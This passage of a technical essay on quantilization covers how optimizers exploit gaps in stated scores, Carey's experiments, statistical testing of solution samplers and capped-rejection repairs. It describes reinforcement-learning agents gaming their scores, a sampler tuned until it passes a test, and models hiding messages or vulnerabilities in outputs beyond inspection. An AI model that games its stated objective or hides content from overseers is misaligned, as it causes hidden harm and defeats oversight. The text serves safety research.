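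Variable order and default values are not always neutral either. A yes-or-no variable could mean "give this crew an extra rest day" or "cancel this crew's extra rest day". A solver that tries "no" first will lean towards less rest with the first wording and more rest with the second. The two models have the same solutions and scores, yet the covariance can have opposite signs. A designer can at least look for this by asking what each variable's default value means in the real world.

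Exploits may also be hard to reach. In the previous section's school example, a search in small steps could never reach one of the solutions from any of the others. If the flawed schedule is similarly isolated, a local search that starts elsewhere will miss it and the covariance will be negative. The same search would also miss an isolated safe solution. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes tended towards stable, trivial solutions, which may be useless but not harmful.

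The argument for a positive covariance is therefore strongest when the gap improves a solution's score, as with tiring rosters, or makes a solution easier to find, as with a specification that accepts zero. Otherwise, the sign of the covariance depends mostly on chance.

### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

Carey's 2019 experiments were an early test of whether quantilizing reduces this kind of exploitation. They used three tasks, each with a stated score that differed from true performance and a set of human demonstrations as the base distribution.

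| Task | Demonstrations | Stated score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely |

Carey trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent on each stated score. All three agents scored highly but performed badly, so strong selection coincided with high hidden cost. These results are weak evidence of how often this happens in general, because Carey designed the tasks to study such failures and chose pinball because players already knew the bumper trick.

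The quantilizers imitated the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of demonstrations. They beat the optimizers, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and pinball, although according to the abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines.

Small samples may explain some of this. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the stated score didn't clearly rise as q fell. An exact quantilizer's expected score can't fall when q does, so this suggests that the pinball networks approximated Q poorly.

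The Hopper quantilizer departed from Q in another way. For each joint, its network predicted the probabilities of pushing forward, pushing back and doing nothing, and the program then applied the average action instead of sampling one. If half the demonstrators pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the robot would do nothing, which none of them had done. The density ratio for such an action is infinite, so the guarantee didn't apply to the system that produced the one clear success over imitation.

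## Can testing show that a heuristic sampler is close enough?

Many fast samplers have no proven guarantees about their output, so developers test them instead. Testing can expose a badly biased sampler, sometimes within a few hundred draws, but it can't establish a quantilizer's harm bound. A sampler can return one solution far more often than it should, yet still too rarely for any test to detect.

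The examples below assume a uniform base. (For other bases, Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, in *On Testing of Samplers*, extend the main test to weighted targets.)

### Why counting draws fails

Counting how often each solution comes up is feasible only for small problems. The problems in Chakraborty and Meel's tests have up to 2^90 (about 10^27) solutions. With that many solutions, nearly every draw is one the tester has never seen before.

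Suppose one sampler is uniform and another never returns half of the solutions. If the tester doesn't know which half might be missing, the only clue is that the second sampler repeats solutions twice as often. In a million draws, the expected number of matching pairs is about 4 × 10^-16 for the first sampler and 8 × 10^-16 for the second, so the tester will see no repeats from either.

Repeated solutions become common only after about √N draws, where N is the number of solutions. Chakraborty and Meel cite a proof that any test based on draws alone needs at least on the order of √N draws. For 2^90 solutions, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion draws, which would take more than 1,100 years at 1,000 draws per second. A useful test should also accept nearly uniform samplers, which requires even more draws. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel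 and Pote, 2023) gives a lower limit for such tests, which is around 10^25 draws for 2^90 solutions.

### Comparing two solutions at a time

Chakraborty and Meel's test, Barbarik, gets around this limit by also running the sampler on new problems:

1. Barbarik draws one solution from the sampler under test.
2. It draws another from a reference sampler that should be exactly uniform. Chakraborty and Meel used SPUR.
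3. It builds a new formula that permits only these two solutions. Extra variables allow each solution to be completed in the same number of ways, and help the new formula resemble the original.
4. It runs the tested sampler on the new formula many times and counts how often each solution appears.
5. If the split is too uneven, it rejects the sampler. Otherwise it tries another pair, and accepts the sampler if enough pairs pass.

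A biased sampler tends to return a solution it oversamples in step 1, while the reference sampler usually returns a more ordinary one. If the tested sampler is 50 times as likely to return the first solution as the second, the first should make up 50/51, or 98%, of the results in step 4. A few dozen draws are enough to detect this, whether the original problem has a thousand solutions or 2^90.

A sampler with a smaller preference for one solution can pass. With the 2019 settings, the first round rejects a sampler only if one solution makes up more than about 84% of the results, a preference of roughly five to one.

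The method assumes that the sampler's relative preference between the two solutions is the same on the new formula as on the original. Chakraborty and Meel called this the non-adversarial assumption, and later papers call it subquery consistency. An acceptance depends on this assumption, but a rejection doesn't, because an almost-uniform sampler should split its samples evenly between the two solutions on the new formula too.

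Even a sampler that wasn't designed to fool the test can violate the assumption. In the earlier example of a school with three places, a solver that chooses variables and values at random admits Ann, Bob and Cat with probability 15/48, and the twins with Ann with probability 11/48. If we allow only these two solutions and leave out Barbarik's extra variables, the first coin toss on the twins, Bob or Cat determines which solution is chosen. Each solution then has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bias disappears.

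The bias disappears in the same way however large it is. If a city solves 400 independent copies of the school problem this way, the sampler's ℓ1 distance from uniform is about 1.67 out of a possible 2, and the plan that admits the trio everywhere is about 6 × 10^38 times too likely. But when a formula allows only two plans, whichever two they are, the sampler still chooses between them by a fair coin toss at the first decision where they differ. Barbarik's extra variables complicate the calculation, but there is no obvious reason they would bring the original bias back.

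### The 2019 results

Chakraborty and Meel used Barbarik to test three samplers on 101 problems. It rejected QuickSampler and Search Tree Sampler (STS, from Ermon and colleagues) on all 101, using about 250 samples each time. It accepted UniGen2, a version of the hashing-based UniGen, on all 101, using about 1.73 million samples per problem.

These results clearly improved on ordinary statistics, which had failed to separate the three samplers in an earlier comparison using tens of thousands of samples from each. UniGen2 also passed a stricter standard than its theorem guarantees, which suggests that the theorem is conservative.

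Chakraborty and Meel took the results as strong support for their assumption. The rejections show that QuickSampler and Search Tree Sampler kept enough of their bias on the new formulas for Barbarik to detect it, but other samplers might not.

### A sampler tuned to pass

Golia, Soos and colleagues used Barbarik to develop a new sampler, CMSGen (*Designing Samplers is Easy*, 2021). They started with an existing SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat, randomized its choices of variables and values, and adjusted other settings until Barbarik accepted the results. CMSGen passed on all 50 test problems and was much faster than UniGen3.

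Golia and colleagues don't claim that CMSGen is uniform on every formula, and they acknowledge that a sampler could pass by being uniform only on Barbarik's two-solution formulas. Passing is also weaker evidence when developers have used the test to choose the sampler's settings.

A year later, the same four researchers introduced ScalBarbarik to find the weakness (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022, *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers*). It makes one of the two solutions harder to reach by requiring the sampler to also solve a puzzle based on SHA-1, a function that scrambles data in a way that is difficult to reverse. The other solution comes with an easy puzzle that has exactly as many answers, so a uniform sampler should still return each solution half the time. The tester sets the difficulty by changing the number of scrambling rounds.

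CMSGen does poorly at this because it abandons its current choices and starts again after 100 dead ends. SAT solvers restart like this to avoid getting stuck in an unpromising region. If CMSGen has chosen the hard solution, it may restart before finishing the puzzle, and it may then choose the easy one on the next attempt.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each attempt heads for either solution with equal probability, always finishes the easy one, and finishes the hard one with probability s before a restart. The hard solution then makes up s/(1 + s) of the results, which is 50% for s = 1 but only 9% for s = 0.1. (The model ignores anything the solver learns between attempts.)

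Soos and colleagues also tried CMSGen with restarts after 300 and 500 dead ends. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each version passed. A dash means they reported no result.

| SHA-1 rounds | CMSGen, restart at 100 | Restart at 300 | Restart at 500 | UniGen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| 11 | 41 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| 12 | 19 | – | – | 50 |
| 13 | 0 | – | – | 50 |
| 15 | 0 | 37 | 42 | 50 |
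| 18 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 50 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

CMSGen ran more slowly and sampled more evenly when it waited longer before restarting, but every version failed once the puzzle was hard enough. QuickSampler and Search Tree Sampler failed on all 50 problems at each difficulty tested, from 10 to 13 rounds.

These failures occurred on problems that involve reversing SHA-1, so they don't show how biased CMSGen would be on a crew timetable. But real problems also have some solutions that are easier to find than others. In the simple model, if nearly all near-optimal schedules have s = 0.001, a rare easy schedule is almost 1,000 times as likely as it should be. That would be especially dangerous if the schedule is easy to find because of a gap in the scheduling model.

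### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 study by Zeyen and colleagues, CMSGen failed all five statistical tests, on real formulas and on three sets of artificial ones. For one test, which counts repeated solutions, they chose the number of draws for each formula so that a uniform sampler would produce about ten matching pairs.

| Sampler | Average matching pairs | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
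| UniGen3 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| STS | 16 | 6 | 1,055 |
| SPUR | 34 | 12 | 306 |
| QuickSampler | 488 | 5 | 29,873 |
| CMSGen | 77,232 | 32 | 3,846,964 |

These counts give a lower limit on the largest ratio of actual to uniform probability. The probability that two independent draws match is Σ P(a)², which is at most the largest P(a). The largest ratio is therefore at least the expected number of matching pairs divided by ten. For CMSGen's worst formula, this suggests that some solution is at least 380,000 times as likely as under uniform sampling. The lower limit for its median formula is only about 3. The true ratio may be far higher in both cases.

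The figures for SPUR are a problem for Barbarik, which used SPUR as its uniform reference. Zeyen and colleagues point out that Barbarik's results are unreliable if the reference isn't uniform. They also found that a sampler's test results depend on the choice of formulas. KUS passed every test on two of the three artificial sets and nearly every test on the third, but failed three of the five tests on real formulas.

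Developers still use Barbarik. Nadel and colleagues (2026) used it to test their graphics-card sampler, GPAP-S, on 65 circuit problems, and it accepted both GPAP-S and CMSGen on all of them. They had kept only the problems on which Barbarik also accepted SPUR, to guard against a bad reference. But they used the original Barbarik without the SHA-1 puzzles, so CMSGen's success doesn't contradict the 2022 failures. GPAP-S also assigns values at random and works out the consequences, much like the solver in the school example, so an even split between two solutions is weak evidence about its bias on the full problem.

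Other recent tests measure distance more efficiently. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) estimates the total variation distance from a known distribution by fixing some variables and sampling the rest. The method needs on the order of n²/ζ⁴ draws for n variables and an accuracy of ζ. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lachesis, which tests programs that draw whole numbers from standard distributions, such as the Poisson. Lachesis ran up to 1,000 times faster than the previous best method. One of its two algorithms provably accepts samplers with a small multiplicative error, the kind that keeps the harm bound. But the algorithm is guaranteed to reject a sampler only when the total variation distance is large, so a sampler with a very large density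 ratio may pass.

### What a passed test leaves open

Barbarik's guarantee has the same weakness. In the 2022 study, the theorem guarantees that Barbarik rejects a sampler with 90% probability only if the sampler's ℓ1 distance from uniform is at least 1.6, which is a total variation distance of 0.8. A sampler that draws evenly from 20% of the solutions and never returns the rest is this far from uniform. Nadel and colleagues set the threshold at 1.8, which corresponds to using only 10% of the solutions.

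Acceptance in the 2022 study therefore rules out only distances of 0.8 or more, even if the consistency assumption holds and the tester makes no mistake. By the earlier total variation bound, an accepted sampler could still add nearly 0.8 × c_max to the expected cost, or almost $8 million if the worst schedule does $10 million of harm.

In practice, Barbarik rejects many samplers that are closer to uniform than this, but it is unlikely to detect a sampler that favours only a very small share of the solutions. Soos and colleagues needed 2,173 samples to accept a sampler. Their equations give 41 pairs with 53 draws each, so the tested sampler supplied only 41 solutions to the original problem, and all the other draws came from formulas with two solutions.

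Suppose a problem has 2^90 solutions, and a sampler returns one flawed solution with probability p and otherwise draws uniformly. Barbarik can detect the bias only if the flawed solution is among its 41 draws from the sampler. The table assumes that the sampler is consistent and that Barbarik always rejects it once the flawed solution appears.

| Probability of the flawed solution | Ratio to uniform | Chance that Barbarik rejects |
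|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^26 | 99% |
| 1% | 10^25 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10^24 | 4% |
| 0.0001% | 10^21 | 0.004% |

In the last row, the flawed solution would have only a 0.2% chance of appearing even if all 2,173 draws came from the original problem. If that solution causes harm C, the sampler's expected cost is C/1,000,000, which is 10^21 times the exact quantilizer's expected cost. The quantilizer's guarantee is supposed to hold for any C.

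A stricter threshold would require a very large number of draws. The flawed solution in the last row changes the total variation distance by only one in a million. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 2023 method would need around 10^28 draws, ignoring constant factors, to measure a change that small for 90 variables.

Detecting this particular bias takes much less sampling if we count repeats. After 4.7 million draws, the flawed solution has a 95% chance of having appeared at least twice, while a uniform sampler would almost certainly have produced no repeats. GPAP-S generated over two million samples per second on the simpler circuits, and at that speed the test takes a couple of seconds. But a billion draws without a repeat would still only show, with 95% confidence, that no solution has a probability above about 5 × 10^-9, so the largest ratio could still be 6 × 10^18.

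A similar result holds for differential privacy. Pure differential privacy requires a cap on the largest probability ratio. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that no finite number of samples can verify this cap if the tester knows nothing else about the program, because an output the tester has never seen could have an unacceptable ratio. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility to procedures that only try to disprove the guarantee.

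Gilbert and McMillan show that an untrusted description of the program's output probabilities makes verification possible, but it requires at least on the order of 1/p samples, where p is the smallest probability. With 2^90 equally likely outputs, that is about 10^27 samples. Someone testing a quantilizer is in a similar position, since the target distribution is known and the largest possible ratio is N instead of infinity.

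A tester can measure the probability of one named solution with far less work. Kumar and colleagues fix the solution's values one variable at a time, estimate at each step how often the sampler chooses the solution's next value, and multiply the estimates. For the school's trio, one could estimate how often the sampler rejects the twins, which is 5/16 of the time. Rejecting the twins determines the choices for the other three children, so the trio's probability is also 5/16.

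This also relies on the sampler being consistent. If the tester starts with Ann instead, the sampler admits her 26/48 of the time. Once her place is fixed, it chooses between the trio and the twins with equal probability, so the estimate is 13/48 instead of the correct 15/48. The tester also needs to know which solution to check, but the designer of a quantilizer doesn't know which ones are harmful and can't check all 2^90.

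Each acceptance also applies only to the formula tested. January's and February's timetables are different problems, and KUS's results show that success on one collection of formulas may not carry over to another. The airline would have to repeat the test every month, using a uniform reference sampler that can handle the full timetable. With the 2022 settings, that sampler would have to supply 41 uniform draws. A quantilizer needs only one, so an airline that can run the test could use one of those draws as its schedule.

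## How can the bound be restored when the sampler is biased?

If the designer can calculate how likely the sampler was to return each solution, they can undo the bias by rejecting most draws of the solutions it returns too often. This works for language models and other programs that build a solution in steps with known probabilities. Ordinary solvers don't report those probabilities, so their users have to adapt the method, optimize less, or accept a guarantee that covers fewer kinds of harm.

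### Capped rejection

The designer draws a solution a from the biased sampler and accepts it with probability

min(1, κ × γ(a)/P(a))

where κ is a number the designer chooses. After a rejection, the designer draws again. A solution with a density ratio below κ always passes, and one with a ratio of 10κ passes one time in ten.

A single attempt returns a with probability P(a) × min(1, κγ(a)/P(a)), which is the smaller of P(a) and κγ(a). Let Z be the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the sum of these probabilities over all solutions. Repeating until an attempt succeeds divides each probability by Z, so the final probability of a is at most κγ(a)/Z and the largest density ratio is at most κ/Z.

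In the airline example, suppose the sampler returns the flawed schedule half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 near-optimal schedules. With κ = 500, κγ(a) is 0.0005, so the flawed schedule passes one time in 1,000 and the others pass 99.9% of the time. On each attempt, every schedule then has a 0.0005 chance of being drawn and passing, so Z = 0.5 and the largest ratio is 500/0.5 = 1,000, as for the exact quantilizer. The expected cost falls from $5 million to $10,000, and the airline needs two attempts on average.

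Setting κ to the desired factor of 1,000 would give a largest ratio of about 2,000, because Z would be 0.501 and rescaling divides the probabilities by Z. Lowering κ reduces this ratio, κ/Z, but requires more attempts.

No acceptance rule does better than the capped rule. Suppose some rule has acceptance rate Z and keeps every density ratio at or below F. Each attempt then returns a with probability at most F × Z × γ(a), and also at most P(a). The capped rule with κ = F × Z reaches the lower of these two limits for every solution, so it accepts at least as often and its largest ratio is at most F. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for image generators in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*. For a given average number of draws, a capped rule brings the output as close as possible to the target by any measure in a family that includes KL divergence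 and total variation distance.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses capped rejection to stop generative models from copying protected works. The trusted distribution is a model trained without the work in question. The paper proves the κ/Z bound and that the repaired output is within total variation distance 1 − Z of the original, so the repair changes little if the sampler rarely exceeds the cap.

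A stricter version of the rule, which rejects every output above the cap, was tested on an image generator. Copies of two images made up about 2% of the generator's training data, and it reproduced them. The rule rejected 3.5% of the generator's output, and with the rule applied, none of 2,000 generated images was a copy.

The cap applies only to a single draw. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet Vyas and colleagues' standard and still let users obtain verbatim copies, partly because the standard gives no guarantee for a series of prompts. The airline has the same problem if harm depends on the combination of several months' schedules.

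### Limiting the number of attempts

The designer may not know Z, and overestimating it makes the bound look tighter than it is. Limiting the number of attempts to R gives a bound that doesn't depend on Z. Each attempt returns a given action a with probability at most κγ(a), so R attempts return it with probability at most Rκγ(a). If every attempt fails, the designer can draw from the base, which adds at most 1 to the factor. With κ = 500 and R = 2, the factor is at most 1,001, and the airline gets a near-optimal schedule 75% of the time.

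The idea of stopping after R attempts comes from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). The paper addresses a related problem, in which a designer has several models and believes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model would produce that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. For example, if the values for three models are 0.5, 0.002 and 0.001, and s = 2, the algorithm accepts the output less than 1% of the time. After R rejections it returns nothing.

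Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling's chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This could help a designer who has several candidate base distributions and doubts one of them. In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It returned nothing for 37% of prompts with R = 1 and always returned a picture with R = 4. The test was easy because the dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture zero.

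The method's main weakness is that it nearly always returns nothing when the language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, which may happen even if the models are harmless. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks acceptance probabilities after failures and gives less weight to models that seem unsafe for the task.

### Which samplers report their probabilities?

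A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a known probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This still works if a program enforces a constraint by blocking forbidden tokens at each step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) explains why such blocking distorts the output. For example, if no word may exceed five letters, the model can write "fixed mortg" before the rule takes effect, and then has no sensible way to continue.

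If z is the share of probability on permitted tokens at a given step, blocking the other tokens multiplies the answer's density ratio by 1/z, so twenty steps with z = 0.5 make an answer about a million times likelier than under the original model. Capped rejection can correct this using only the product of the z values.

Finding z exactly means checking every token in a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues' algorithm checks far fewer and estimates z without bias. It uses the estimates to reweight a group of partly written answers, which corrects the distortion on average. However, picking one answer from a small group is not an exact draw, so reweighting alone doesn't cap the ratio.

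SAT and integer-programming solvers are harder to correct because many search paths can lead to the same solution, and P(a) is the sum of their probabilities. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem with their image generator, so they capped the probability of each whole path instead of the picture's. This also caps the probability of the final picture, but the factor they proved was about 2^501. They argue that even this bound may be meaningful, because an independent model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of around 2^-7,680.

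For a very simple solver, working with routes gives an exact repair. In the school example, a solver that takes the applicants in random order and tosses a coin for each open choice admits the trio with probability 5/16, averaged over all orders. For any one order, though, a solution's probability is 1/2 raised to the number of coin tosses. This is 1/2 for the trio if the twins come first, and at least 1/8 for every solution.

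The school can therefore accept each result with probability 1/8 divided by this figure. Each attempt then has a 1/8 chance of producing each of the four solutions, whatever the order. The accepted solution is exactly uniform, and finding one takes two attempts on average.

Real solvers also backtrack, learn from dead ends and restart, so different sequences of coin tosses can end at the same solution. A designer could switch these features off and count every dead end as a failed attempt, but on a tight timetable nearly every attempt would fail. The acceptance rate also falls as problems grow. For a plan made of 20 copies of the school problem, accepting or rejecting the whole plan would take about a million attempts. Accepting or rejecting each copy separately would take two attempts per copy, but the parts of a real timetable depend on each other.

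### Solutions the sampler never returns

Rejection can't produce solutions that the sampler never returns. As κ falls, the output approaches the base distribution restricted to the solutions the sampler can reach. The lowest possible factor is therefore 1 divided by the total base probability of those solutions, which is 2,000 if the airline's sampler can reach only half of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules. If a solver always returns the same schedule, rejection only makes it take longer to return that schedule.

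Mixing in base draws fills the gaps, but it does little to reduce the largest ratio. If a fraction λ of the final choices come from the base and the rest from a sampler with a largest ratio of M, the new largest ratio is

(1 − λ) × M + λ

The biased airline sampler has M = 500,000. Replacing half its output with base draws lowers M only to about 250,000. To reach 1,000, the airline would have to take 99.8% of its schedules from the base, which gives up nearly all of the optimization. Capped rejection reached an M of 1,000 with two attempts per schedule.

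The airline could instead mix first and then apply capped rejection, discarding schedules that aren't near-optimal. But the missing schedules would still appear only when the base produces them. With a half-and-half mixture, the airline would need about 2,000 attempts to give every near-optimal schedule its proper share, compared with 1,000 if it drew only from the base.

### Choosing a larger q

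The designer can also abandon the biased sampler and choose a q large enough for rejection sampling from the base distribution. Verine and colleagues prove that rejection sampling with an average of at most K draws can produce exactly those distributions whose probabilities never exceed K times the base probabilities. A designer who can make 100 base draws per decision can therefore raise probabilities by a factor of up to 100, and can't accidentally exceed that limit.

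Restoring the bound lowers the score. In the next table, the savings of feasible schedules relative to the average schedule follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the base's expected hidden cost is $10. The last column shows Carey's guarantee, which is the expected score minus the limit on hidden cost.

| q | Average draws | Expected saving | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed net saving |
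|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | $175,000 | $100 | $175,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $267,000 | $1,000 | $266,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $337,000 | $10,000 | $327,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $396,000 | $100,000 | $296,000 |

Moving from q = 0.001 to q = 0.01 cuts the number of draws by 90% and the expected saving by about a fifth. Suppose a biased sampler at q = 0.001 returns some schedules up to r times as often as the exact quantilizer does. If their average savings are equal, the biased sampler has a guarantee of about $337,000 − r × $10,000. This is better than the guarantee from exact sampling at q = 0.01 only if r is below about 7. The unrepaired sampler has r = 500, so it has no useful guarantee.

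The trade-off is much steeper when good solutions are extremely rare under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that imitation is otherwise the best choice.

### Guarding only against learnable costs

All these repairs guard against every possible cost function, even one that penalizes only a single arbitrary schedule. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post about quantilizers proposed guarding only against costs that a program can compute efficiently and learn from examples. One program would search for a cost function on which the system's cost is more than 1/q times the base's, and the system would train to avoid such costs.

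The discussion also describes the search as a betting game. Suppose a program sees equal numbers of actions from the system and the base, and may bet that an action came from the system. It wins $1 if it is right and loses $1/q if it is wrong. It profits on average only if it finds a type of action that the system takes more than 1/q times as often as the base.

Imitation learning already uses a similar contest. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from every strategy found so far. The learner then searches for a new strategy that the classifier labels as the expert's. A quantilizer would need a looser version that allows differences of up to a factor of 1/q.

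This test could catch tiring rosters before anyone has thought about fatigue. If 0.01% of base schedules give crews mostly daytime rest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can produce such schedules at most 10% of the time, so a solver that produces them 40% of the time would fail. "Mostly daytime rest" is also a simple pattern to learn.

### How accurate would the sampler have to be?

Complexity theorists have studied almost the same condition. Impagliazzo and McGuire (2020), in *Comparing computational entropies below majority*, call a distribution "pseudodense" if it passes a density test for every function f in a chosen class. With a general base in place of their uniform one, the condition is

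E_P[f] ≤ (E_γ[f] + ε)/q

where f takes values between 0 and 1, and ε is a small allowance for error. For a cost in the class with a maximum of c_max, this gives

E_P[c] ≤ (E_γ[c] + ε × c_max)/q

The allowance ε has to be small compared with the base probability of the harm. For a disaster with a base probability of one in a million and q = 0.001, ε = 10^-5 allows an expected cost of 0.011C, 11 times the exact quantilizer's limit. To stay within 1.5 times that limit, ε can be at most 5 × 10^-7.

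The number of draws needed to check the condition depends on the size of the class of tests, but not on the number of solutions. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each test, there are at most 2^1,000 tests. By a standard union bound, and ignoring constant factors, checking them all with ε = 10^-5 takes around 70 million base draws and 70,000 draws from the sampler. Nobody can run 2^1,000 tests one by one, so in practice a learning algorithm would search for a test that the sampler fails, and it could miss one that exists.

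Even so, this requirement is much weaker than a cap on every density ratio. Suppose there are 10^15 feasible schedules, 10^12 of them near-optimal, and the airline always chooses from a fixed list of 3.5 million near-optimal schedules picked once at random. With 95% confidence, the list matches the exact quantilizer to within 0.01 on all 2^1,000 tests. But its largest density ratio is about 290 million, compared with 1,000 for the quantilizer.

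Under stronger conditions, a sampler that passes the tests resembles a distribution that actually obeys the cap. This is the dense model theorem, which grew out of work on prime numbers by Green, Tao and Ziegler. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues note in *Dense subsets of pseudorandom sets* (2008) that the theorem's proof works for very general families of tests.

In Impagliazzo and McGuire's version, the class must include majority votes among many simpler tests. For q = 0.001 and a final accuracy of 0.01, ε has to be 10^-5 and each vote combines around 70,000 tests, ignoring constant factors. They prove that the theorem fails for some classes that can't compute majorities, such as small circuits of fixed depth. With such a class, a sampler can pass every test without resembling any distribution that obeys the cap, although the bound still holds for each cost in the class.

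### What learnable costs leave out

Some harms have no learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide messages in ordinary-looking text or images, or vulnerabilities in code, that no practical inspection of the output can find. A cap on the density ratio still limits these harms, because it doesn't depend on recognizing them. In Taylor's share-trading example, a million buy and sell decisions encode a dangerous program, which a learner would have to recognize from the trades.

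Like any other test, a learner can also miss rare harms, because a flawed schedule that the sampler returns once in 100,000 draws may never come up. Training can make this worse, because a system penalised for detectable harm may shift towards high-scoring actions whose harm the learner doesn't detect.

The discussion of Taylor's post reports no experiment, but later work has developed some of the methods needed. A classifier trained to distinguish a solver's output from base draws can also estimate P(a)/γ(a), which capped rejection needs and a solver can't supply. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and assigns a 99.9% probability that a schedule came from the solver, the estimated ratio is 999. Verine and colleagues use such estimates for image generators, and Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio when a policy's probabilities are too hard to compute.

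If the estimate for some solution is too low by a factor of t, the bound weakens from κ/Z to tκ/Z. The repair therefore covers only harms that follow patterns the classifier has learned. The classifier must also be trained on many near-optimal base draws, which are scarce enough that the designer turned to a solver.

If the designer can measure a particular harm, Prinster and colleagues' method is more practical. It starts close to the safe policy and raises the cap β step by step, stopping before the estimated harm exceeds a chosen tolerance. In tests on three datasets, where a program chose which examples to learn from, the method kept constraint violations at the 20% tolerance and still reduced prediction error. The guarantee covers average harm, not each decision, and requires a known maximum loss.

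An airline that measures crew alertness could set β this way for fatigue. If the capped policy's acceptance rate is Z, the same cap would also keep every other hidden cost within β/Z times its level under the base.
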